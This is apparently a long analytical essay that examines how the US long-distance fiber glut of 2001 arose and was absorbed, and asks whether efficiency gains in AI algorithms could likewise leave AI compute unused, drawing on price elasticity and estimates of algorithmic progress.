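### How empty the network was

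In 2001 and 2002, some analysts reported that 97% of the national network was unused, while others reported that most of its main routes were nearly full. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001), a short trade article, gives the second view. The consultancy TeleChoice and its biggest telecoms client, the carrier Williams Communications, maintained that only three US routes had a glut. The estimates conflict much less when we sort them by what they measure.

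| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Estimator | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands lit | 35% | Merrill Lynch | Lightwave |
| Strands carrying traffic | 10% | TeleGeography | Laser Focus World |
| Channels lit on the strands in use | 10% | TeleGeography | Laser Focus World |
| Potential capacity into Chicago that was lit | 1.3% | TeleGeography | Laser Focus World |
| Average traffic as a share of equipped Internet backbone capacity | 5–15% | RHK | Laser Focus World |
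| Average use of active capacity on all US networks | 3% in a 2001 study, 10.7% in a 2002 one | Merrill Lynch | Lightwave |
| Routes between major cities at or near capacity | Over 63% | TeleChoice | *Is Fiber Glut Real?* |

Only the first two rows conflict directly. The FCC survey offers a rough way to choose between them. At the end of 1996 AT&T, which owned the most fiber, had lit 53% of it. Suppose that carriers as a group had lit half of their 2.95 million miles and then lit no more. By the end of 2001 the lit strands would have been about 6% of the 24 million miles in the ground. Getting from there to 10% would have taken a moderate amount of new lighting, while 35% would have required carriers to light almost six times as many strands as in 1996. TeleGeography's figure seems more likely for long-distance fiber. (Dreazen quotes a third figure, also from TeleGeography, that only 2.7%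 of installed fiber was in use, without explaining what counted as use.)

The other rows measure different layers of the network, so they can all be true, and we can multiply some of them. If 1% of potential channels were lit, as TeleGeography's two figures imply, and traffic filled 10% of that lit capacity, average traffic was about a thousandth of what the fiber could have carried. Laser Focus World cites an estimate by Odlyzko that all traffic on the US Internet backbone averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, less than half of what one strand could carry with 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second.

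One strand could not have carried all the traffic, because different traffic was going to different places. About 40 companies ran Internet backbones, often side by side. Each transmission speed was four times the one below it, so a carrier that outgrew one speed had to buy far more capacity than it needed. Many carriers also kept live spare fibers in case of a cut.

Carriers also have to build for the busiest moments. OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, started from Merrill Lynch's estimate of average use, 10.7% of capacity, and assumed data traffic peaked at ten times its average. It concluded that peak demand was already 107% of capacity and predicted a shortage within a year. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were five or six times the average, which would put peak use at 54% to 64%. Laser Focus World gives a factor of three or four, which would put it at 32% to 43%. Planners usually wanted to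 add capacity when peak use reached 70%.

The lit part of the network may therefore have been moderately busy, and nearly full on some routes, while almost all of the potential capacity sat unused. TeleChoice's figure was high because it excluded dark fiber, a reasonable choice for someone who needs to buy a connection soon. But a carrier whose lit channels were full could add transmitter cards or light another strand without digging a new trench, so a full route was not evidence that anyone needed more fiber.

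### Trenches, strands and leases

Carriers installed much of this unused fiber deliberately, because extra strands cost little compared with digging. Suppose that digging a mile of trench costs 100 units, and that adding more strands to the cable while the trench is open costs 2 units a mile. Ignoring interest, the extra strands are worth buying if the carrier sees more than a 2% chance that it would otherwise have to dig again. Waiting to buy the electronics also lets the carrier get the latest equipment, according to the FCC survey.

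A new cable should start out nearly empty. Richard Mack of KMI told Lightwave that a carrier might want a cable to last 10 or 15 years before laying another. If demand quadruples every four years, it grows 32-fold in ten, so a cable just large enough for ten years begins about 3% full. Carriers had bought the spare strands to prepare for growth, but WDM upset these plans by letting them carry more traffic on the strands they were already using.

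Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, asks whether carriers dug too many trenches. Rights of way, conduit, equipment huts and fiber are sunk costs, because they can't be moved or used for anything else. The terminal equipment that lights the fiber is also expensive, but its owner can resell it or move it to another route. A company that has sunk money into a route tends to stay in the market even through bankruptcy, as US railroads did in the nineteenth century, so overbuilding sunk assets does lasting damage to the industry.

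The count of 19 national fiber networks in 2001 overstates how much was built, because many carriers had not built most of their routes. They had bought or swapped "indefeasible rights of use", long leases that give one carrier dark fiber or conduit space on another's route, typically for 20 years. Hogendorn used company filings, press releases and network maps to separate the route miles each carrier owned from those it shared through such leases. Between 1997 and 2001, the route miles that carriers reported rose from 134,510 to 396,125, but the miles they owned rose only from 115,068 to 210,516, so almost two thirds of the added miles were shared.

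At one extreme, Level 3 owned nearly all of its 15,639 miles. At the other, EPIK, a Florida company, reached 11,500 miles mainly through leases, then shrank back to 1,244 miles in its home state within a year. When a tenant like EPIK withdraws, the fiber stays in the ground and the owner can lease it to someone else.

Hogendorn also tested for preemption, meaning that carriers expand to claim a market before their rivals do. The test compares each carrier's decisions to expand with its market share, its rivals' expansion and the industry's revenue. A simple model of preemption fitted the data on total miles adequately under three of the study's four definitions of a large expansion, but it failed for owned miles under three of the four. Hogendorn concludes that entry was excessive only in swaps and leases, not in the physical building of networks.

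That conclusion may be a little generous to the builders. By Hogendorn's own index, the telecoms industry's revenue per owned mile fell by about a third between 1997 and 2001. The study also measures routes and doesn't count the strands in them, so its results are compatible with an enormous surplus of fiber. If its figures and Odlyzko's cover roughly the same carriers, we can combine them to divide the 500-fold growth more finely:

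| Source of growth, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Factor | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| More miles of owned route | 1.8 | 10% |
| More strands per mile of route | 2.7 | 16% |
| More capacity per strand | 100 | 74% |

Building new routes was the most expensive part of the work but added the least potential capacity. Carriers added far more by putting extra fiber in each route, and equipment makers added even more by improving the devices carriers could attach to it. This supports a limited version of the first premise. Better technology can create a large surplus while demand is growing quickly, even without wildly excessive construction, if the older equipment is already in place and demand does not respond fast to the extra capacity.

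The leases mattered more for competition. They let a company offer national service without digging, and prices fell as more carriers competed over the same routes. A carrier could lose money in this market even if it forecast demand correctly. The clearest example is Global Crossing, which built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a consortium of established telephone companies. In the 2023 mailing-list discussion, Odlyzko explained that its business plan had correctly assumed that demand would double about once a year, but had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. The rivals got all three, and many were building for traffic they thought was growing ten times as fast.

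## What became of the unused fiber after 2001

Leasing a 155-megabit line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to TeleGeography figures in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) puts the price below $150,000 as early as the first quarter of 2002. TeleGeography also found that the highest price for a given line was often four times the lowest, so any single figure is approximate.

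Mark reports that prices between major US and European cities had fallen about 70% a year for three years. Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut*, a trade article from 2002, reports that long-haul prices fell by an average of 70% over two years. Both figures come from TeleGeography, but after two years prices would be at 9% of their original level by Mark's figure and 30% by Light Reading's. Prices may have fallen fastest between the largest cities, where most of the new carriers had built.

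### Why bankruptcy didn't remove the surplus

Once a carrier has paid for its cables and equipment, carrying another customer's traffic costs it almost nothing. If it is also in debt, it will accept nearly any price rather than leave a line empty. The United States had 16 to 18 large carriers, but Blaik Kirby, a consultant, told Light Reading that a national market could usually support four or five.

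Cheap fiber alone could not have pushed prices down this far. An analyst in the same article put the cost of lighting a strand at 10 to 20 times the cost of the dark fiber, so even free fiber would have cut the total cost by only 5% to 9%. The rest of the fall must have come from equipment that carried more traffic per dollar, and from carriers selling lit capacity for less than it had cost them.

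Prices fell more slowly once carriers could no longer afford steep cuts. Wholesale prices in most major markets fell only 10% to 20% in 2007, according to TeleGeography figures in *Average Capacity Prices Dropped 10 to 20% in 2007* (2008), a blog post. The price per megabit fell faster because customers were replacing small circuits with large ones, which cost less per megabit.

By then many of the companies that built the fiber had failed. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in June 2001. Light Reading's 2002 list adds Global Crossing, Williams Communications, McLeodUSA, FLAG Telecom, Yipes and Metromedia Fiber Network, the last of which had defaulted on its debt. *Telecommunications and Bankruptcy*, a notice from the technology policy center Silicon Flatirons, also names WorldCom and ICG.

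These failures removed very little capacity. 360networks gave up some dark routes but kept all its lit ones running. Gerena warned that carriers emerging from bankruptcy might push prices down further by selling excess capacity or offering cheap service to win back customers. Robert Atkinson, a telecom policy researcher at Columbia University, told Gerena that the industry would recover when it had fewer suppliers, since the capacity wasn't going away.

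Buyers paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost. Caslon Analytics, an Australian research firm, cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 US companies sold over $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion, or about 13 cents on the dollar. 360networks' transatlantic cable cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million, about 2 cents on the dollar. Singapore Technologies paid $250 million to rescue Global Crossing, which had a $10 billion network.

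The original investors could not recover what they had spent on this capacity. The new owners had much less to recover, so they could make money at prices that had ruined the builders.

### Who ended up with the fiber

Level 3 avoided bankruptcy and became the largest buyer. Its purchases included WilTel, formerly Williams Communications, which the financial company Leucadia had controlled since 2003. Network Computing's *Level 3 To Buy WilTel* (2005) reports an agreed price of $680 million in cash and shares. By the time the deal closed that December, the total was $825 million, according to Light Reading's *WilTel Sale Completed* (2005). The increase came mostly from $100 million in cash that Leucadia left in WilTel, and also from a rise in Level 3's share price.

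In 2006 Level 3 agreed to pay $1.4 billion for Broadwing, which had a 19,000-mile intercity network. It had also recently bought TelCove for $1.2 billion and Looking Glass Networks for $165 million (Willkie, 2006). In 2011 Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for $3 billion. Consolidation had still not made the business very profitable. *Internet's backbone fuses* (Woolley, 2011) notes that Level 3 ran the largest single part of the Internet but had a market value of only $2.7 billion, because dozens of companies could carry the same data between the same cities.

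Zayo, founded in 2007, grew the same way. In *ZAYO Group Assessment*, Dixon counts 37 acquisitions in the company's first nine years. The best known may be AboveNet, formerly Metromedia Fiber Network, which Zayo bought in 2012 for $2.2 billion, according to Fox Business' *Zayo Takes AboveNet Private for $2.2B*.

Google wanted fiber for its own traffic. Light Reading's *Google's Own Private Internet* (2005) reported that Google was buying up fiber and asking manufacturers to bid on roughly $100 million of WDM equipment. The company had also taken 270,000 square feet in a Manhattan building where many networks connect. One likely motive was to avoid paying other carriers to deliver its data. The article relies largely on unnamed people at carriers and manufacturers, and Google did not comment, so the amount of fiber it bought and the price it paid are unclear.

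Ownership of the long-distance routes became more concentrated than in 2001, when 19 companies had national networks, though many of them relied largely on leased fiber. In 2016 CenturyLink, which already owned Qwest, agreed to buy Level 3 for about $34 billion. *Complaint* (2017), the Department of Justice's filing against the merger, describes the two as among only a handful of companies with robust nationwide intercity networks. Few owners were willing to sell dark strands. The department argued that the merger would reduce competition for dark fiber on 30 routes between cities, because the two companies were either the only sellers or two of three. It proposed a settlement that required them to give another company long-term rights to 24 strands on each of those routes.

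A country can therefore have far more fiber than it uses while a customer on a particular route has only two possible suppliers.

Use of the routes is spread more widely than ownership. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) mapped the US long-haul fiber of 20 large providers from company maps and public records. It identified 542 separate conduits, a term that here includes shared trenches. Of these, 90% held fiber from at least two providers, and 54% held fiber from at least four. But the heaviest users are often very large companies themselves. Firms like Google buy dark fiber because it is much cheaper for them than lit service. By 2024, content providers dominated traffic across the North Atlantic (Burdette, *Submarine Cable Connectivity in the Atlantic*, TeleGeography presentation, 2024).

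### Whether demand filled the network

Dave Taht, the engineer who started the 2023 mailing-list discussion *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had often heard that using up the fiber took at least a decade. The growth of demand makes this sound plausible. Cablefax, a cable-industry newsletter, reported TeleGeography's finding that international capacity needs rose more than 22-fold in the seven years to 2009, or about 56% a year. Carriers met the demand mainly by adding wavelengths to fiber they already had, and nearly 90% of the US network operators in TeleGeography's survey planned to light more in 2010.

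US traffic grew almost as fast. Wikipedia's *Internet traffic* reproduces estimates from Odlyzko's Minnesota project, which put US backbone traffic at 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month in 2002 and 3.4 to 4.1 million in 2011. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, traffic rose 35-fold, or about 49% a year.

If a network starts with a share *u* of its capacity in use and demand grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, the time until it is full is:

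years to fill = log(1/*u*) ÷ log(1 + *g*)

| Share in use at the start | Years to fill at 56% a year | Years to fill at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 5% | 7 | 8 |
| 1% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 17 |

The starting share depends on what we count. If we start from the roughly 1% of potential channels that carriers had lit, the network fills in the early 2010s. If we start from average traffic, which was closer to 0.1% of potential capacity, it fills near the end of that decade.

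In the formula, every route is equally busy and average traffic can reach 100% of capacity, although carriers need spare capacity for traffic peaks and cable breaks. *No Information Super Traffic Jam?* (2007), a blog post, quotes the president of a research firm as saying that long-haul networks had historically run at 30% to 40% of capacity. A network that started at 1% would reach 35% in about eight years at the faster rate.

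The formula's most important simplification is to hold the capacity of each strand fixed. Capacity per strand rose a great deal on the Atlantic. Laser Focus World reports that around the end of 2002, the cables there had 2.7 terabits per second of lit capacity and a potential of 12.3. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2012* (2012) puts lit capacity at 7.5 terabits in 2007 and 16 in 2011, and attributes that entire rise to upgrades of existing cables. Burdette notes that nobody built a new North Atlantic cable between 2004 and 2014.

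By 2011, operators had lit about 30% more capacity than the route's whole potential in 2002, on nearly the same set of cables. The comparison is rough because the two sources may count the two halves of ring-shaped cables differently. Customers were using less than half of the lit capacity, or under 8 terabits. That would not quite have filled the route's 2002 potential, but Kirby had suggested that filling it might take 400 years.

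The share of potential capacity that was lit barely changed, because better equipment kept raising the potential. It was 22% on the Atlantic around the end of 2002, in the middle of the glut. *Lit Capacity*, a chapter of a submarine cable industry report, gives an average of 18% on major routes since 2015, when companies were again building cables every year or two. We therefore can't tell from a low lit share whether a route has a glut, as Mauldin (2017) explains in *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*.

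New construction may be a better sign of how long the surplus lasted. *Submarine Cable Map 2012* counts more than $17 billion of submarine cables entering service worldwide in 2000 and 2001, but only $10 billion over the next six years. *Transatlantic Region*, from the same industry report, attributes a 12-year gap in Atlantic cable building to the glut and the financial crash. Building resumed in 2015. By that measure the Atlantic surplus lasted about 12 years, although some of the new owners may have wanted their own cables even while others had spare capacity.

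### Old strands and empty pipes

On land, demand could absorb the potential capacity even if little of the old fiber was ever lit. Odlyzko told the mailing list that he had the impression, from talking with people in the industry, that much of the fiber from around 2000 was never lit because better fiber came on the market. In some cases, carriers had instead blown the new fiber through conduits they had left empty. He asked the list for solid data, even from just one large carrier.

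A rough calculation supports him on the first point. The Minnesota estimate for 2011 works out to an average of 10 to 12.5 terabits per second for the whole US Internet backbone. With the best common equipment of 2002, a strand carries 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second each, or 0.8 terabits per second, so 13 to 16 strands could have carried all that traffic. Allowing for peaks of four times the average raises the number to at most about 62, still fewer than the 96 strands in one of Level 3's old cables. With 100-gigabit channels, two strands could have carried the average traffic and seven could have carried the peaks.

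In practice, carriers needed many more strands than the estimate, which leaves out private traffic, because they ran parallel networks to different places and kept spares. But no single route had to carry the whole country's Internet traffic, and Odlyzko, quoted in the 2007 blog post, said that most routes had hundreds of strands. Many of these probably stayed dark because carriers kept upgrading the equipment on the strands already in use.

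The evidence for the reuse of conduit is firmer. *Level 3 Ups Conduit Installation through Inter-city Network* (Fiber Optics Online, 1999) reported that Level 3 would bury 10 to 12 conduits along its 16,000-mile network and at first put fiber in only one. Lumen, formerly CenturyLink, now owns those conduits and the ones that Qwest, Broadwing and WilTel laid. *Lumen beefs up long-haul network with 6M miles of fresh fiber* (Fierce Network) describes a project to replace the old fiber in this conduit with new low-loss strands. Lumen had already installed 6 million strand-miles along 24,000 miles of route, an average of 250 strands, compared with 96 in the old cables.

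If Lumen had one old cable on each of those routes, the project replaced about 2.3 million strand-miles, or roughly a tenth of all US long-distance fiber in 2001. This estimate covers only one owner, and it doesn't measure how much of the old fiber was ever lit. Lumen may have used many of those strands for years before replacing them.

Lumen replaced them so that signals could travel farther. Its technology chief, Andrew Dugan, told Fierce Network that some new optical equipment had a materially longer reach on the newer fiber. Converge Digest quotes him as saying that intercity networks without spare conduits are hard to upgrade and end up stuck with old fiber. Lumen sells dark fiber, so it has an interest in this argument, but it is also spending heavily on the project.

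AI has since increased demand for this conduit. According to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025), Lumen plans to add 34 million intercity fiber miles by the end of 2028, partly in conduit from the dot-com boom. It is also acquiring rights to conduit on 55 other routes that the old conduit doesn't cover. TelecomTV reports that Lumen's newest cable fits twice as much fiber into the same conduit. By 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc, Lumen's target had grown to 58 million fiber miles by 2031. That is more than twice what all US carriers had in long-distance routes in 2001.

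Demand did catch up with much of what the boom had built. Operators kept the old fiber under the Atlantic and replaced the equipment at its ends, but on some of the main US routes they replaced the fiber too and kept the conduit. The common account is therefore wrong about which parts of the network were used.

### Cheap capacity and the growth of traffic

Traffic growth slowed after the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. If a shortage of capacity had been holding traffic back, growth should have surged instead. US Internet traffic doubled in 2001 and grew 85% in 2002, according to an estimate in Laser Focus World, while the price of the Los Angeles–New York line fell by two thirds. More traffic was still added in 2002 than in 2001, because the base had doubled. Odlyzko reports in *Threats to the Internet* that growth had slowed further, to 50% or 60% a year, by about 2008.

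At those rates, carriers earned little from serving more traffic. Odlyzko pointed out that if traffic grows 50% a year while costs fall 33%, total cost stays the same (1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1), and in a competitive market revenue would stay flat too. He thought the industry should worry more about traffic growing too slowly than about being overwhelmed.

The response was weak partly because few Internet users bought long-distance capacity themselves. Data going from an office in one city to an office in another crosses a "last-mile" line to the first city's metropolitan network, then an intercity route, then the second city's metropolitan network and last-mile line. The transfer can't be faster than the slowest of these links. A 700-megabyte film takes about 28 hours to download over a 56-kilobit modem, but less than 20 minutes at 5 megabits per second.

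The surplus was also smaller closer to the customer. Laser Focus World reports that total bandwidth within the six most competitive US metropolitan markets was half the long-haul bandwidth passing through them. A widely quoted figure at the time was that only about 5% of business buildings were connected to fiber, although nobody seemed to know its source or which buildings it counted.

Local connections are harder to overbuild because a trench to one building earns money only from its occupants, while a trench between Chicago and New York can carry traffic for millions of people. Gerena describes how the new local carriers concentrated on dense business districts and neglected small companies, which took more sales and support staff to serve relative to the revenue they brought in. In rural areas, high-speed access could cost 10 to 20 times as much as in cities.

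Price and habit limited broadband adoption, as did wiring. A telecoms industry official told Gerena that even in cities where broadband had been available for several years, generally no more than 10% of the market bought it. Carriers didn't want to pay to light more fiber for new services until they had customers, but without those services customers had little reason to pay for broadband.

In his 2001 slides, *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko predicted that the glut would take a long time to absorb and that last-mile access and slow installation would become the main constraints. He also thought that traffic growth had a natural limit even without those constraints, because people, software and networks adjust at different speeds.

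South Korea and Hong Kong, which both had good access, fit both predictions. South Korea's traffic grew extremely fast for a short time around 2000, when broadband spread widely, and then returned to roughly doubling each year. Hong Kong's home connections were far faster than American ones, and its traffic per person was about six times the US level, but by the end of 2007 its traffic was growing only about 20% a year. Better access seems to have raised traffic sharply for a while, until something else became the limit, perhaps how much people wanted to watch or download.

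Cheap backbone capacity still mattered for what came later. At the 2000 price, a fully used 155-megabit line from coast to coast cost about $1.33 for each hour of video at 1 megabit per second. At the 2002 price it cost 14 cents. Someone who watched three hours a day would have cost a video company about $120 a month for the long-distance link alone in 2000, and about $13 in 2002. It is hard to see how a free video site could have paid the first price out of advertising. (A large company would have bought bigger circuits and paid less in both years.)

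The same applies to cloud services, which let customers rent computing in distant data centers. Burdette lists connections between companies' own data centers, and from data centers to customers, among the main reasons for new demand. When Google began buying fiber in 2005, it could build such a network from existing parts. This doesn't prove that the glut caused cloud computing's growth, because carriers could have laid new fiber for a customer of Google's size, though probably later and at a higher price.

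Video traffic grew rapidly once enough homes had broadband. According to *No Information Super Traffic Jam?*, video made up 50% to 60% of the traffic on Level 3's Internet backbone in early 2007, compared with 5% to 10% five years earlier. If Level 3's total traffic grew at the national rate in the Minnesota estimates, its video traffic rose about 80-fold over those years, while everything else rose five- or sixfold. The total grew about 62% a year, slower than during the boom, and would have grown about 41% a year without video.

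## Do efficiency gains leave AI compute unused?

Carriers ended up with dark fiber because their fiber's capacity rose 500-fold while demand for transmission grew far more slowly. Better algorithms will likewise leave AI chips unused if demand for AI work rises little when its price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%.

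### When a better algorithm needs fewer chips

Let *W* be the amount of AI work of a given quality that people buy, and *p* its price. If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, then *W* = *k* × *p*⁻ᵉ, where *k* is a constant. Now suppose a better algorithm lets each chip do *E* times as much work, and the price falls by the same factor. People buy *E*ᵉ times as much work, and each unit takes 1/*E* as much compute. This gives:

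compute needed after ÷ compute needed before = *E*ᵉ ÷ *E* = *E*ᵉ⁻¹

If efficiency rises tenfold, the compute needed falls to about a third when *e* is 0.5 and roughly triples when *e* is 1.5. When *e* is 1, people spend as much as before and use the same number of chips. Economists call the case where *e* is above 1 the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

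Between 1997 and 2001, *E* for fiber was about 100 and demand grew only 4-fold, so carriers needed about 4% as many strands as before. Even if prices had fallen 100-fold and this had caused all the growth in demand, *e* would have been only about 0.3.

The formula holds the rental price of compute fixed, but owners with idle chips will usually cut it until it barely covers electricity and other running costs. If the rental price falls by a factor *R*, the work gets cheaper by that factor on top of the efficiency gain, and the ratio becomes *E*ᵉ⁻¹ × *R*ᵉ. Suppose owners can still cover their running costs at a fifth of the old price. After a tenfold efficiency gain with *e* at 0.5, customers then need 71% of the chips rather than 32%. If *e* is above about 0.59, the price cuts attract enough work to keep every chip busy, although the owners may never recover what they paid for the chips.

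Demand also responds more strongly to efficiency gains in some uses of AI than in others. If half of all compute goes to uses with an elasticity of 0.5 and half to uses with an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold efficiency gain raises the total compute needed by 74%, even though the average elasticity is 1. The compute needed for the second half rises by much more than the compute needed for the first half falls.

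The biggest omissions are time and quality. Customers may need months or years to reorganize their work around cheaper AI, so *e* tends to be lower just after a price cut than later. The same research that makes AI cheaper also makes it better, so people buy work that no model could do before at any price. Demand can also grow for unrelated reasons, such as more companies trying AI. If *G* is the growth in demand that doesn't come from lower prices, the compute needed changes by a factor of *G* × *E*ᵉ⁻¹ × *R*ᵉ. A surplus appears only if the supply of chips grows faster than that.

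### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year, but they come from studies that measure different things. The highest estimate is from a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025). Most of the figures concern pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

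| What the estimate holds fixed | Models compared | Yearly fall in training compute | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting text | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Score on a set of benchmarks | Recent models, leaving out those known to imitate stronger ones | 6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Score on a set of benchmarks, median result | Those using the least compute for their score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | Scher |
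| Score on a set of benchmarks, weighted average | The same | 57-fold | Scher |

For each score in a series on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least training compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. Scher calls this catch-up progress. It includes gains from every method available to followers, such as training on a stronger model's output. It differs from progress at the frontier, which is the extra capability that the best developers get from better algorithms at a given level of compute.

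The catch-up method is very sensitive to which model first reaches a score. At one score level, the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year because Grok 3, the first model to reach it, used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. However, removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. A direct comparison also suggests fast progress. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests.

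Some of this progress doesn't save compute. A commenter on Scher's post objected that newer models may score well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Reasoning models also reach higher scores by using more compute per answer, but Scher counts only training compute.

The 3-fold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Epoch AI reports a critique by Parker Whitfill, who showed that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

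Some efficiency gains also depend on compute used to train other models. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a gain, since the two designs are not that different, and suspects that much of it came from better training data. Some of that data comes from stronger models. An early example is DistilBERT, which learned to imitate a model called BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT needed BERT to learn from, so training both took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

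High catch-up rates are therefore weaker evidence for a surplus than they seem. They show that existing AI work soon needs few chips, but part of that reduction is possible only because someone else recently used a great deal of compute on a frontier model.

### Efficiency that depends on scale

To explain the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, Gundlach and colleagues describe each new method's contribution with a function, *f*(*C*). If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of accuracy, the new one needs *C* ÷ *f*(*C*). Small and large developers benefit equally if *f* is the same for every *C*, but the largest training runs benefit most if *f* rises with *C*.

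Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In experiments on small Transformers, replacing one modern component with an older one usually changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain from all the improvements was 7.9-fold, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

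Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. For both types, the error above an unavoidable minimum shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the ratio of compute, we find that *f*(*C*) grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, which suggests that the later refinements help about equally at every scale.

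The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper recommended devoting too much of the budget to model size. A 2022 paper, known as Chinchilla after its model, corrected this, and the correction improves efficiency more in larger runs.

For a typical notable model of 2023, the study estimates a gain of 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the better division of the budget and 2.6-fold from everything else it considered. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

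The total is much less certain than that percentage. The experiments used very small models, and Epoch AI notes that the study extends their trends across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even under the more favorable of two ways of testing this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a total of 6,930-fold to the same research, though it gives the same 2.6-fold for the changes that don't depend on scale. Even 3,360-fold leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which better data might account for.

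If the result is roughly right, algorithms differ from WDM in a way that makes a surplus less likely. WDM multiplied a strand's capacity by the same factor whether its owner lit one strand or a hundred. Developers gain most from a scale-dependent algorithm when they make their training runs bigger, so a developer who uses it to do an old job on fewer chips gives up part of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on scaling compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If so, a surplus that led developers to stop expanding would also slow the efficiency gains that helped cause it.

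The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models became common. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

### What buyers did when prices fell

The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the overall trend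 from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

We can't put 13 into the formula as *E*, because prices also fall when chips improve, when sellers accept lower margins and when companies sell at a loss to win customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an attempt to separate the effects of better chips and lower margins from the effect of better algorithms. For models that anyone may download and run, better hardware lowered the price of achieving a fixed score about 1.3-fold a year, and better algorithms lowered it about 3-fold a year. On one science test, the 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic figure is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

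Prices per token fall at a different rate from the cost of an answer, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the token price for a given level of benchmark performance falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites research that found the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold a year on a harder set.

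Evidence on how buyers respond to prices comes mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used day-to-day differences in what competing providers charged for the same model to estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1. Some of that response comes from customers switching providers, which does not add to total demand, so the elasticity of the whole market should be lower. The paper concludes that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it found that some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that their users consumed more tokens in total.

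On this evidence alone, better algorithms should be freeing up chips. With a 3-fold efficiency gain each year and an elasticity of 0.8, the compute needed would fall by about 20% a year if nothing else changed.

Models that were state of the art in 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) similarly found that list prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models followed no clear trend, largely because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

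Not all users upgrade to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly choose much weaker ones. Models may soon be as good as the second group needs, and its work will then need fewer chips each year. Whether this leaves chips unused overall depends on how quickly programming and other demanding uses grow.

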